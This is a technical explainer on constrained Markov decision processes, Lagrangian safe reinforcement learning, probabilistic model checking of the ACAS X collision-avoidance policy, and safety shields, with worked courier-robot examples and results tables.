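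The expected total reward is p(1 + a) + (1 − p)b. The worst case is p = 0, where the reward is b, so the linear program sets b = 0.5. All rules with b = 0.5 and a from 0 to 0.5 have the same worst-case reward, because no robot is at the site in that case. Without the limit, the best rule is a = b = 1, which puts the robot at the site with certainty. Of the tied rules, a = b = 0.5 is the closest to this one. If the run starts with p = 0.5, its expected reward is 1 unit, compared with 0.75 for the tied rule with a = 0.

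The algorithm also guarantees an expected reward. From a starting distribution x₁, the policy earns Σ x₁(s) · U₁(s) on average, so the best policy within the limits earns at least that much. In the example, U₁ is 1.5 at the site and 0.5 in the yard. The guarantee does not show how far the policy is from the best one, but the highest expected reward without the limits is an upper bound, so the engineer can calculate the largest possible gap.

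El Chamie and Açıkmeşe tested the algorithm on vehicles that move on a 3 by 3 grid and all start in one cell at the edge. The most rewarding cell is on the opposite edge. The probability of a vehicle being there is limited to 0.5, and the limit for the cell between them is 0.05. The best unconstrained policy put 0.8 of the probability in the middle cell and later all of it in the most rewarding one. The algorithm's policy met every limit. When decision rules tied, choosing the one closest to the unconstrained optimum brought the reward nearer to the unconstrained maximum.

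Requiring each rule to be safe from every allowed distribution can be far too strict. For the courier, an allowed distribution could already have 0.05 of its probability in *crash*, and any further risk would then break the limit. Both *short* and *drive* carry some risk, so no rule meets this requirement, even though always taking *long* stays within the limit. The algorithm suits limits on crowding, where probability can leave a state again. Small risks can still accumulate there, so with a limit of 0.05 per step, a vehicle could be certain to pass through the middle cell at some point in 20 steps.

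### Learning with a price on violations

Linear programs need a list of states and known probabilities. A humanoid robot that balances on two legs has neither, so engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning and have to bring the limit into the training. The most common way is the Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the objective. For the courier, the learner minimises

expected steps + λ × (crash probability − 0.05).

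The multiplier λ is at least zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (crash probability − 0.05))

The step size η controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is safer than necessary.

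At price λ, *short* costs 1 + 0.10λ and *long* costs 2.25 + 0.0125λ. The two are equal at λ = 100/7, or about 14.3. This is also the value of a looser limit, since raising the limit by 0.01 would save about 0.143 steps. Suppose the learner starts with λ = 0 and η = 100 and finds the cheapest route in every round. It takes *short* three times while the price rises to 15, and then repeats this cycle forever:

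| Price λ | Cheapest route | Crash probability | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | *long* | 0.0125 | −3.75 |
| 11.25 | *short* | 0.10 | +5 |
| 16.25 | *long* | 0.0125 | −3.75 |
| 12.5 | *short* | 0.10 | +5 |
| 17.5 | *long* | 0.0125 | −3.75 |
| 13.75 | *short* | 0.10 | +5 |
| 18.75 | *long* | 0.0125 | −3.75 |

The learner takes *short* in three rounds out of seven, so its average policy over the cycle is exactly the linear program's optimum, but no single round produces that policy. An engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one that is either slower than necessary or crashes twice as often as the limit allows. A smaller step size reduces the swings in the crash penalty, but the policy still jumps from one route to the other.

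Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random, any of which may badly violate the constraint. Storing all the policies also takes a lot of memory, so in practice engineers deploy the last one.

Lu and colleagues make the last policy converge by rewarding randomness in the choice of actions, measured by entropy. The policy then shifts gradually from one route to the other as the Lagrange multiplier changes. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the courier takes *short* with probability 3/7 when the multiplier is about 14.6, and the multiplier can settle there. Their fastest primal-dual algorithm needs a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the allowed error in reward and constraints, so halving the error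 takes about 11 times as many updates. The proof covers tables of action probabilities and a simple class of policies built on fixed features, but not deep networks.

Deep networks change gradually, which softens the jumps, but the oscillation remains. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the oscillation to the way the Lagrange multiplier accumulates past errors, which makes it react late and then overshoot. The paper instead updates the multiplier with a PID controller, a tool from control engineering that responds to the current violation (the proportional term, P) and to how fast the cost is changing (the derivative term, D), as well as to the accumulated errors (the integral term, I).

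### How well the limits hold during and after training

Most experiments use simulated robots and limit the expected cost of an episode, often to 25. In many tasks, each step in a forbidden zone or above a speed limit adds at most one unit to this cost. A policy that meets the limit may therefore be unsafe for many steps in every episode. The results below do not give crash probabilities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on the expected cost does not guarantee that every run stays below it.

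Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and compared the basic update of the Lagrange multiplier with the PID version. The table shows the average cost over the last 5 per cent of training on four navigation tasks, with ten training runs for each entry.

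| Task | Basic, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Basic, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

The basic update ended above the limit in three of the eight cases, by at most 7 per cent. The PID version did so in four, once at almost three times the limit. Spoor and colleagues used the same PID settings throughout, so better tuning might help. Training runs also differed in ways the averages don't show. On the Circle task with a limit of 10, the basic update averaged 9.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so some of the ten policies probably exceeded the limit.

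A larger comparison is more favourable to the basic method. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25. PPO with the basic Lagrangian update ended within the limit on 96 per cent of the tasks, compared with 79 per cent for the PID version and 12 per cent for PPO without any constraint. Staying within the limit reduced its reward, which was the highest of any safe method on only two of the 24 tasks. The limit was also easy to meet on some tasks, since even unconstrained PPO stayed below it on two of the eight easiest.

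Policies keep to the limits much less well during training. Tomilin and colleagues examined four methods on the easiest tasks, and all four clearly exceeded the limit on two of them, because the learner has to find out which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. On every task where the basic or PID version exceeded the limit, the PID version did so by less. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), policies trained with the basic update were over the limit for 90 per cent of training on a task where a car has to press buttons. PID reduced this to 85 per cent, and the paper's own method, which uses a more elaborate controller to set the penalty for violations, reduced it to 50 per cent. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but a robot learning in a warehouse would have real collisions.

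Good results during training do not always carry over to the finished policy. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tests methods on operations research problems, found this problem in Lagrangian methods that learn from stored experience. The stored data come from older policies, so the cost estimates may not fit the current one. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a Lagrangian method on a simulated quadrotor had a violation rate of 35 per cent at the best point in training and 59 per cent for the final policy. A hard override that replaced unsafe actions had no violations, by construction. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) also restricts the controller's choices directly, because the guarantees of Lagrangian methods apply only in the long run and need not hold during training.

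Mestres and colleagues try to keep the policy safe during training without an override. Their algorithm estimates how much the policy currently violates the safety limit and how that would change with the network's weights. It then chooses the update closest to the one that would improve the reward fastest, among those that keep a safe policy safe and move an unsafe one towards safety. With high probability, a policy that starts safe stays within the limit throughout training, apart from an error that depends on the bias and noise of the estimates.

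On a squatting task for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, the algorithm achieved a very similar reward to PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, with fewer constraint violations. It achieved a higher reward and fewer violations than constrained policy optimisation, an older method. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied from task to task. The trained policies also worked on the physical humanoid and on a small drone that had to avoid obstacles.

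The theorem does not cover these experiments. It allows a direct limit on the probability of ever being unsafe, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that such limits balance reward and safety better than limits on accumulated cost. But learning tended to stall when the signal recorded only whether a whole run was safe, so Mestres and colleagues trained with a smoothed and discounted cost instead. They also used far fewer simulated runs than the theorem requires. For a network with 100,000 weights, an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.001 per update and gradient estimates between −1 and 1, their formula requires about 400 million runs before every update. The evidence for the humanoid's safety is therefore the violation rate measured in simulation, which an engineer has to judge like any other estimate from sampled runs.

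## A worked case: an optimised collision-avoidance system, then checked

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. For decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a policy that engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory computed by solving an MDP. Other researchers then applied model checking to early versions of the policy and found behaviour that the optimisation had not ruled out.

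A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed a weakness of the older rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS instructed one aircraft to climb, but its pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft, which was also descending. The designers of ACAS X therefore treated pilots' reactions as uncertain.

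### From costs to a look-up table

The original design comes from Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. Its simplest version has one other aircraft, the intruder, approaching head-on. Five variables make up the state:

| Variable | Values in the grid |
|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to the own aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
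| Vertical rate of the own aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | the same |
| Time until the aircraft pass each other | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | 23 combinations |

This gives about 8.7 million states. Once a second, the policy gives either no advisory or an advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse its direction or end it. A near-collision occurs if the height difference is less than 100 feet when the aircraft pass.

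When pilots are not following an advisory, their aircraft accelerate up or down at random. The resulting heights and rates usually fall between grid points, so the model divides the probability among the surrounding points, giving more to the closer ones. For example, it represents a height difference of 130 feet as 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability 0.3. This preserves the average but adds randomness that the real aircraft do not have.

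The penalty is 1 for a near-collision, 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.009 for a strengthening and 0.01 for a reversal. A reward of 0.0001 for each second without an advisory favours policies that end advisories once they are unnecessary. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose these numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", although they deliberately made the penalties for alerts small compared with the penalty for a near-collision.

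Backward induction then finds the best policy. Let T_t(s, a) be the expected total cost of choosing advisory a in state s when t seconds remain, and let c(s, a) be its immediate cost. For each t from 1 to 40,

T_t(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · min_{a′} T_{t−1}(s′, a′).

At t = 0, the cost is 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table.

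The aircraft carries this table. Every second, the system estimates the current state, averages each advisory's costs at the surrounding grid points and selects the advisory with the lowest average. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the system advised the pilot to descend.

In a million simulated head-on encounters, the new policy had three near-collisions and TCAS had 169, although TCAS alerted over 40 per cent more often. The simulation favoured the new policy because the policy had been optimised under the same assumptions about pilots and aircraft. One assumption was that every pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds.

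### What the queries found

To check the design, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt the MDP from the 2011 report. They could not access the version then under development, so their figures describe a prototype. In their model, the pilot starts to follow a first advisory with probability 1/6 each second, and a later one with probability 1/5. The model has 13 combinations of advisory and pilot behaviour, and 4.8 million states.

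Fixing the policy turns this model into an induced Markov chain. The first query was for the probability of eventually reaching a near mid-air collision (NMAC), written `P=? [ F NMAC ]`. Among all states 40 seconds before the aircraft pass, the highest probability was 6.92 in 10,000. This is the risk per encounter with an intruder, and most flights have no encounter.

Most of these near-collisions happened because the pilot responded late. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou counted only runs in which the pilot always obeyed at once, the highest probability of a near-collision fell to 2.30 in 100 million. This is a conditional probability, which standard PCTL cannot express. It equals the probability that the pilot always obeys at once and a near-collision occurs, divided by the probability that the pilot always obeys at once.

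The second figure probably understates the risk for a perfectly obedient pilot, because selecting runs in this way gives less weight to those with several advisories. The pilot immediately obeys both a first advisory and a strengthening with probability 1/6 × 1/5, so such a run counts only a thirtieth as much as one without advisories. For a pilot who always obeys immediately, near-collisions of this type could be up to 30 times as likely, or about 7 in ten million, which is still about a thousandth of the original figure.

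The checker also produced likely sequences of events leading to a near-collision. In one, the own aircraft starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute. It would pass well above the intruder, so the policy gives no advisory. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb. Seven seconds later, the policy issues a descend advisory, which it strengthens after another second. The intruder starts to reduce its climb just as the first advisory is issued, and the aircraft pass only 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the most likely failure with an obedient pilot required such an unlucky sequence.

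A second query looked for states where the policy gives no advisory although the probability of a near-collision is above 0.1:

`P=? [ F (P>=1 [ X COC ] & P>0.1 [ F NMAC ]) ]`

COC means "clear of conflict", the message for no advisory. If both aircraft were level, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of passing, this situation was certain to occur. After responding to an advisory, a pilot in level flight needs about five and a half seconds to climb 100 feet at the advised acceleration and rate. When little time is left, an advisory is unlikely to help but still adds a cost of 0.01, so giving none has a lower expected cost. The costs do not include the risk that "clear of conflict" could mislead a pilot who is about to collide. Such cases were rare, with a probability of at most 0.3 per cent from any starting state.

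The third query concerned split advisories, which the policy switches off and then on again. In one example, it advises a climb for two seconds, switches the advisory off and a second later advises a descent. The pilot still gets a reversal, with a misleading all-clear in between. A direct reversal would have carried a penalty of 0.01. Ending the first advisory and starting a new one carries the same penalty but earns a reward of 0.0001 for the second without an advisory. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that this small difference may have encouraged the split.

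The published formula for this query is too broad:

`P=? [ F (!COC & P>=1 [ X COC ] & P>0 [ F !COC ]) ]`

The last part should require a later advisory, but `F` includes the present state, where an advisory is already active, so it is always true and the formula counts every advisory that ends. An LTL formula such as `F (!COC & X (COC & F !COC))` would count only split advisories. The example is a real split advisory, but probabilities computed with the published formula would be too high.

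Engineers could include split advisories in the optimisation by distinguishing "no advisory yet" from "no advisory any more". This would increase the number of combinations of advisory and pilot behaviour from 13 to 14 and let them penalise a second alert separately.

### Why a finer grid led to more near-collisions

The computed risk depended strongly on the grid. The table compares the original policy with one optimised with new costs on a grid twice as fine in height and both vertical rates. The near-collision figures are averages over encounters in which the aircraft would pass close to each other if both kept their initial vertical rates.

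| Evaluation | Near-collisions per 10,000, original policy | Near-collisions per 10,000, finer policy | Alert measure, original policy | Alert measure, finer policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 50 feet and 125 feet per minute | 4.85 | 4.19 | 0.6310 | 0.6306 |
| Steps of 10 feet and 50 feet per minute | 2.90 | 2.31 | 0.6245 | 0.6308 |
| Simulation without a grid | 2.48–2.58 | 2.06–2.16 | not given | not given |

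With the coarser grid, the estimated risk of the original policy was nearly double the estimate from simulation. The extra randomness from the grid probably explains much of this difference. With steps of 100 feet, the model treats aircraft that pass 150 feet apart as a near-collision with probability one half. The estimate fell as the grid became finer in these experiments, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that a coarse grid is not guaranteed to overstate the risk.

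The grid can also change which of two policies looks better. The finer policy had fewer near-collisions on both grids, but it had fewer alerts on the coarser grid and slightly more on the finer grid. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore recommend comparing the final candidates in simulation.

Simulating the original policy over 38,796,000 encounters gave a near-collision risk of between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000, with 95 per cent probability. This is roughly 80 times the risk in the 2011 simulation, though that simulation's three near-collisions in a million encounters are too few for a precise comparison. Both simulations used the same distribution of starting states, so the random response time is the most likely reason for the difference.

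Optimising on a finer grid with the original costs unexpectedly produced policies that gave significantly fewer alerts but had significantly more near-collisions than the original policy on the same grid. Their total cost, which the optimisation minimised, was still lower. With a cost of 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an alert, two fewer alerts per 100 encounters offset two more near-collisions per 10,000 encounters. That increase would roughly double the original policy's simulated risk.

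The costs therefore set how many alerts count as equal to one near-collision, much like the penalty for a crash in the Lagrangian method. When the grid changes, the same costs can lead to a different level of risk, so engineers have to choose them again.

### Finding costs that meet stated targets

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou automated this choice. An expert sets targets, such as a maximum near-collision probability and a maximum number of alerts, and a program searches for costs that produce a policy meeting all of them. It explores the Pareto front, the set of results that no policy can improve on in one respect without doing worse in another. The search works as follows:

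1. Find the best policy for each measure on its own.
2. Join the results found so far by straight lines or flat surfaces. A random choice among the corresponding policies can achieve any point on them.
3. Use each solved MDP to set an outer limit, since no policy can have a lower total cost than the optimum for those costs.
4. Within the target region, find the line or surface with the largest gap to the outer limit. Use its slope to set the next costs, and solve the MDP again.
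5. Stop when enough policies meet the targets, or when the outer limit shows that no policy can.

For the courier robot, the first step finds the short and the long route. The slope of the line between them gives the weight on crash probability at which both routes have the same weighted sum of steps and crash probability. No policy has a lower sum at this weight, so no policy lies below the line. The randomised optimum from the previous section meets targets of at most 1.8 steps and a crash probability of at most 0.05, but a search restricted to deterministic policies finds none that meets both.

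A large model such as ACAS X has many more deterministic policies along the front. In one search with two measures, the first eight policies missed the targets and the next eleven met them. Like other searches for deterministic policies under limits, this one could take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, little more than 100 policies were enough, and every search found a suitable policy or proved that none existed.

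The search also showed that a finer grid was most useful for height. The target was to do at least as well as the original policy on every measure, evaluated on the finer grid. Refining only the height reduced the near-collision probability by about 15 per cent, refining only the two vertical rates reduced it by about 0.5 per cent, and refining all three reduced it by about 17 per cent. Height steps of about 33 feet gave most of the benefit. Refining the height also adds fewer states, because doubling the number of height values only doubles the number of states, while doubling the number of values for both vertical rates quadruples it.

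### Why the analysis needed its own software

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first tried existing model checkers, which could not express the averaging between grid points or load a finished look-up table. PRISM loaded a simplified model without the averaging, but they stopped it after ten minutes, before it had finished converting the model into the form needed for analysis. General tools have improved since 2014. The formally verified solver described earlier handles models with up to 100 million states, but that does not solve the problem of expressing the model.

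Finer grids need far more states. With 101 values each for height and both vertical rates, the model has 536 million states, and the grid with 10-foot steps in the table above has over a billion.

The time until the aircraft pass always falls by one second per step, so the new program only had to keep the values for the previous second, which cut memory use to 2.5 per cent. It also saved memory by recalculating transition probabilities when it needed them instead of storing them. Running on 12 processor cores made it almost nine times as fast. The Pareto searches took about two days, compared with more than a month without parallel processing.

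Simulation was also limited by memory because it needed the complete look-up table at once, so Von Essen and Giannakopoulou could not simulate policies with larger tables than the finer policy above.

### How ACAS X reached service

While researchers studied the prototype, its designers continued to adjust the costs. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of changes over 15 months. In each round, the designers simulated the new policy, compared it with TCAS and changed the costs to correct the most important shortcomings. Early versions alerted less often than TCAS but issued more disruptive instructions to climb or descend. The designers raised the cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the current and the advised vertical rate. The final version issued 28 per cent fewer disruptive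 alerts than TCAS.

To assess safety, the team used millions of encounters from a model built on nine months of US radar data. With TCAS, the probability of a near-collision was 3.60 per cent of the probability without a collision-avoidance system, and with ACAS X it was 1.48 per cent. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near-collisions that would not have happened without its advice. To judge how the system would affect normal traffic, the team also replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters.

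These replays could reveal situations that the MDP left out, such as approaches to parallel runways. In an earlier round, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS during these approaches. The designers later created a separate table for them.

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, went further by exhaustively checking a Markov chain of the aircraft and ACAS X. They computed the probabilities of near-collisions and undesirable sequences of advisories from every state, along with the most likely ways these events could occur. They then confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. This second check is useful because a surprising sequence may result only from the Markov chain's simplifications.

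Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, looked for guarantees that do not depend on probabilities. They considered the slowest response that an advisory allows. After an instruction to climb, for example, the aircraft must always be at least as high as it would be on this slowest path. The advisory is safe if that path stays more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. They proved the general rule with a theorem prover, compared it with the advice in the ACAS X table at the time, and found cases where the table's advice was not safe by this rule.

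The proof covers every permitted response by the pilot, but it assumes that the intruder's vertical rate stays constant, so it does not cover the near-collision that von Essen and Giannakopoulou found, in which the intruder changes its climb twice. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, identify such restrictions on the intruder as a serious limit on earlier guarantees. Simulation also has limits. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, in *Modelling and Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, find that existing validation methods only partly reflect sensor noise and differences between pilots.

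The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, is now in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, US and European standards bodies completed its performance standards in September 2018, and the International Civil Aviation Organization added ACAS Xa to its own standards in November 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* allows large aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. The rule took effect on 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal.

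The versions for unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr) are at earlier stages. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists ACAS Xa and ACAS Xo, its extension for special operations such as parallel approaches, as the only members of the family accepted in European airspace as of April 2025.

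## Choosing between checking and constrained synthesis, and combining them

The designers of ACAS X optimised a policy, and other researchers checked it afterwards. An engineer with a new controller has to decide whether one of these steps is enough and, if not, how to combine them. The table compares checking a finished policy with two forms of constrained optimisation, linear programming and learning.

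| | Checking a finished policy | Constrained linear program | Constrained learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The policy, and a model of the actions it takes | A model of every action, with all probabilities and costs | A simulator or the real system, and a cost signal |
| Requirements | PCTL and LTL, including nested formulas | Limits on expected totals; LTL after building the product with an automaton | Limits on expected totals, often discounted |
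| Result | A probability for each state, and a verdict | The best policy, or proof that none meets the limits | A policy, usually without proof that it is the best |
| Guarantee | Holds within the model, up to numerical error | Holds within the model, up to numerical error | Usually holds only in the long run |
| Scale | Millions of states | Usually fewer states, because the solver handles all the equations together | No list of states needed |
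| Typical failure | The model is wrong or too large | The model is wrong, and the policy uses all the permitted risk | Training moves back and forth across the limit |

### What each route does best

Checking works on any controller whose actions are known, even one with hand-written rules like those of TCAS, and it shows which states and paths are riskiest. Under the randomised policy that the linear program found for the courier, the crash probability is 0.05 from *start* but 0.0125 from *detour*. A checker can also list the most likely paths to a crash. Here, the courier takes the short route and crashes with probability 3/7 × 0.10, or about 0.043, which is 86 per cent of the total crash probability.

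Some requirements are hard to write as an expected cost. Taking the product with an automaton reduces an LTL property to reachability, which a linear program can handle, but nested PCTL formulas are more difficult. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require that, with probability at least 0.9, a controller always remain in states from which its probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.6. An operator might want a human to take over in any other state. Which states are acceptable depends on what the policy does next, so the engineer cannot assign a cost to the unacceptable ones in advance. A checker avoids this problem because the policy is already fixed, so it can evaluate the inner formula first.

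Both checking and constrained synthesis can show that a requirement is impossible to meet. A `Pmin=?` query does this for a single limit, but two limits can each be achievable and still conflict. Some policies for the courier take at most 1.5 steps on average, and others crash with probability at most 0.05. No policy does both, because the fastest one within the crash limit takes 1.71 steps on average. A linear program with both limits has no solution, which proves that they conflict.

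The main advantage of constrained optimisation is that it produces a policy, whereas after a failed check the engineer has to work out what to change. In *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) criticises the usual loop of optimising, checking and adjusting the model because there is no easy way to adjust an MDP so that the next optimal policy satisfies the failed formula.

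### The linear program inside model checking

Checking and constrained synthesis overlap in multi-objective model checking, which determines whether some policy meets several probability limits at once. The standard method comes from *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008; conference version 2007). It uses automata to turn each requirement into the probability of reaching a set of final states, then solves a linear program. This program has the same form as the one for a constrained MDP, with an occupancy measure as its unknowns and flow balance equations as its constraints.

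Without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, because a policy may stay within a set of states forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore first remove all states from which no final state is reachable. They then prove that any achievable combination of probabilities can be achieved with finite expected numbers of visits.

PRISM accepts questions of this kind directly. The courier's optimisation problem becomes

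`multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ])`

where `C` stands for the total over the whole run. The answer is 12/7 steps, the same as before.

Multi-objective model checking can also compute the Pareto front between several probabilities. The exact front can have too many corners to list in polynomial time, but Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the model.

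A policy may need memory as well as randomness to meet requirements about behaviour that never ends. Suppose a patrol robot at its charger can, at each step, either stay or leave for a remote site from which it cannot return. The customer wants a positive probability that it stays forever and a positive probability that it leaves. If a policy without memory leaves with any positive probability at each step, the robot is certain to leave eventually. A policy that tosses a coin once and remembers the result meets both requirements.

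### When a second check is worth doing

Because of this overlap, rechecking an optimised policy against the same limit on the same model provides little new evidence. For the courier, the checker returns 0.05, as expected. Such a check can reveal only mistakes in the encoding, the solver or the transfer of the policy to the controller. For example, the engineer may have mistaken a discounted cost for a probability, or the controller may round a value. If it stores 3/7 as 0.43, the crash probability is 0.0501 and the check fails.

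Checking the policy on a more detailed model can reveal much more. In the earlier version of the courier example, where the battery runs low on the detour, the long route has a crash probability of 0.0225. The optimised policy crashes with probability 3/7 × 0.10 + 4/7 × 0.0225, or about 0.056, which is above the limit. The engineer can optimise again on the larger model, or keep the small model and lower the limit used with it.

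Checking a different property is just as useful. The optimised courier delivers within two steps with probability 0.837, so a customer who expects at least 0.85 will be dissatisfied, even though the policy is optimal for the problem the engineer specified. Checking a property that the costs did not describe also revealed the split advisories of ACAS X.

### Optimising with a check in every round

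Some planning problems discount the reward, although the crash limit should apply to the undiscounted probability. A single set of expected visits cannot represent both, because the visits themselves depend on the discount factor. Teichteil-Königsbuch therefore alternates between optimising and checking:

1. Choose a discount factor, such as 0.9, and solve the linear program with both the reward and the probability limits discounted.
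2. Compute the resulting policy's undiscounted probabilities by model checking.
3. If the policy meets every limit, return it. Otherwise, raise the discount factor to 0.99, then 0.999 and so on, and repeat.

The courier example shows a weakness in this method. Discounting gives less weight to crashes on the detour because they happen later, so the linear program always allows slightly too much use of the short route. The true crash probabilities in the first three rounds are 0.0509, 0.0501 and 0.05001. They approach the limit but stay above it, so the algorithm runs until it reaches its maximum number of rounds. Setting the limit in the linear program to 0.049 solves the problem, because the first policy then has a crash probability of 0.0499. Lower bounds, such as a minimum probability of reaching a goal, do not have this problem, because the true probability is at least as high as the discounted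 one.

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's tests on square grids with three probability limits, the running time rose from 4 milliseconds for 100 states to 12 minutes for 5,625. The checks took only 0.035 per cent of the time on the largest grid, so checking in every round adds almost nothing to the running time, and the linear program limits the size of problem the method can handle. Solvers and computers have improved since 2012, but the difference was so large that the linear program is probably still the limit.

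### Learning within a verified set of policies

Sometimes engineers know how a robot moves but not the cost of each action, such as the energy it uses on different floors. The robot must learn these costs by driving, while staying safe. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) compute a set of allowed actions for each state such that every policy using only these actions meets the crash limit. Any learning algorithm can then explore freely within the set.

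Allowing every action used by some safe policy can also allow unsafe policies. In an example by Junges and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions in each of two states, and the probability limit is 0.3. Three of the four combinations are safe, but taking the riskier action in both states gives a probability of 0.36, even though each of those actions belongs to a safe policy.

A solver therefore has to choose the allowed actions together. It looks for a set of actions along with a certificate of the kind described earlier: a number for each state that satisfies the upper-bound inequality for every allowed action and is at most the limit in the initial state. The full method has four steps:

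1. Find a safe set of actions and add as many further actions as possible.
2. Let the robot learn the cheapest policy within the set, and record the costs it observes.
3. Compute the lowest cost that any policy could have, safe or not, using optimistic estimates for actions the robot has not tried.
4. Stop if the learned policy is cheap enough or matches this lower bound. Otherwise, exclude it and look for another set.

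The method eventually finds the lowest-cost safe policy of the kind it considers, but in the worst case it has to go through all of them. In a test with a robot that had to avoid a janitor, the first set contained an optimal policy. In another, an explorer had to stay in contact with its operator, and the best policy after seven rounds had a cost of 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9. The lower bound did not help there, because an explorer that never communicates uses almost no energy. The largest model had only 1,495 states.

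Restricting the choice to fixed actions can also make the controller slower. For the courier, the only safe set contains just *long*, so the robot needs 2.25 steps on average, about 0.54 more than under the randomised policy.

### Blocking actions one at a time

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions while the controller runs. The simplest kind for probabilistic systems works like the method in Pranger's earlier lava example and blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. The risk is

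risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · Pmin(s′)

Here Pmin(s′) is the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve from s′. For the courier, the risk is 0.10 for *short* and 0.0125 for *long*, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks *short*.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that adds such shields to standard learning software. The user supplies a PRISM model, a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, a threshold and a function that translates the controller's observations into states of the model. The library computes the risks once, before training. A pre-shield then gives the learner a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces a dangerous action after the learner has chosen it. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the replacements can distort what it learns.

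In some states, every action exceeds the risk threshold. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state "dangerous" and allow only the least risky action there. They also generate small decision trees that explain the shield's decisions to an operator. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The shield blocks "keep speed" because that action would take the vehicle to position 5, where even braking would be too late.

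Pranger and Könighofer tested their library on a grid where slippery tiles can carry the robot into lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the robot earned a high reward early in training and had only a few accidents. Without a shield, it also learned the task reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. These results are averages over five training runs. The library currently handles only small state spaces.

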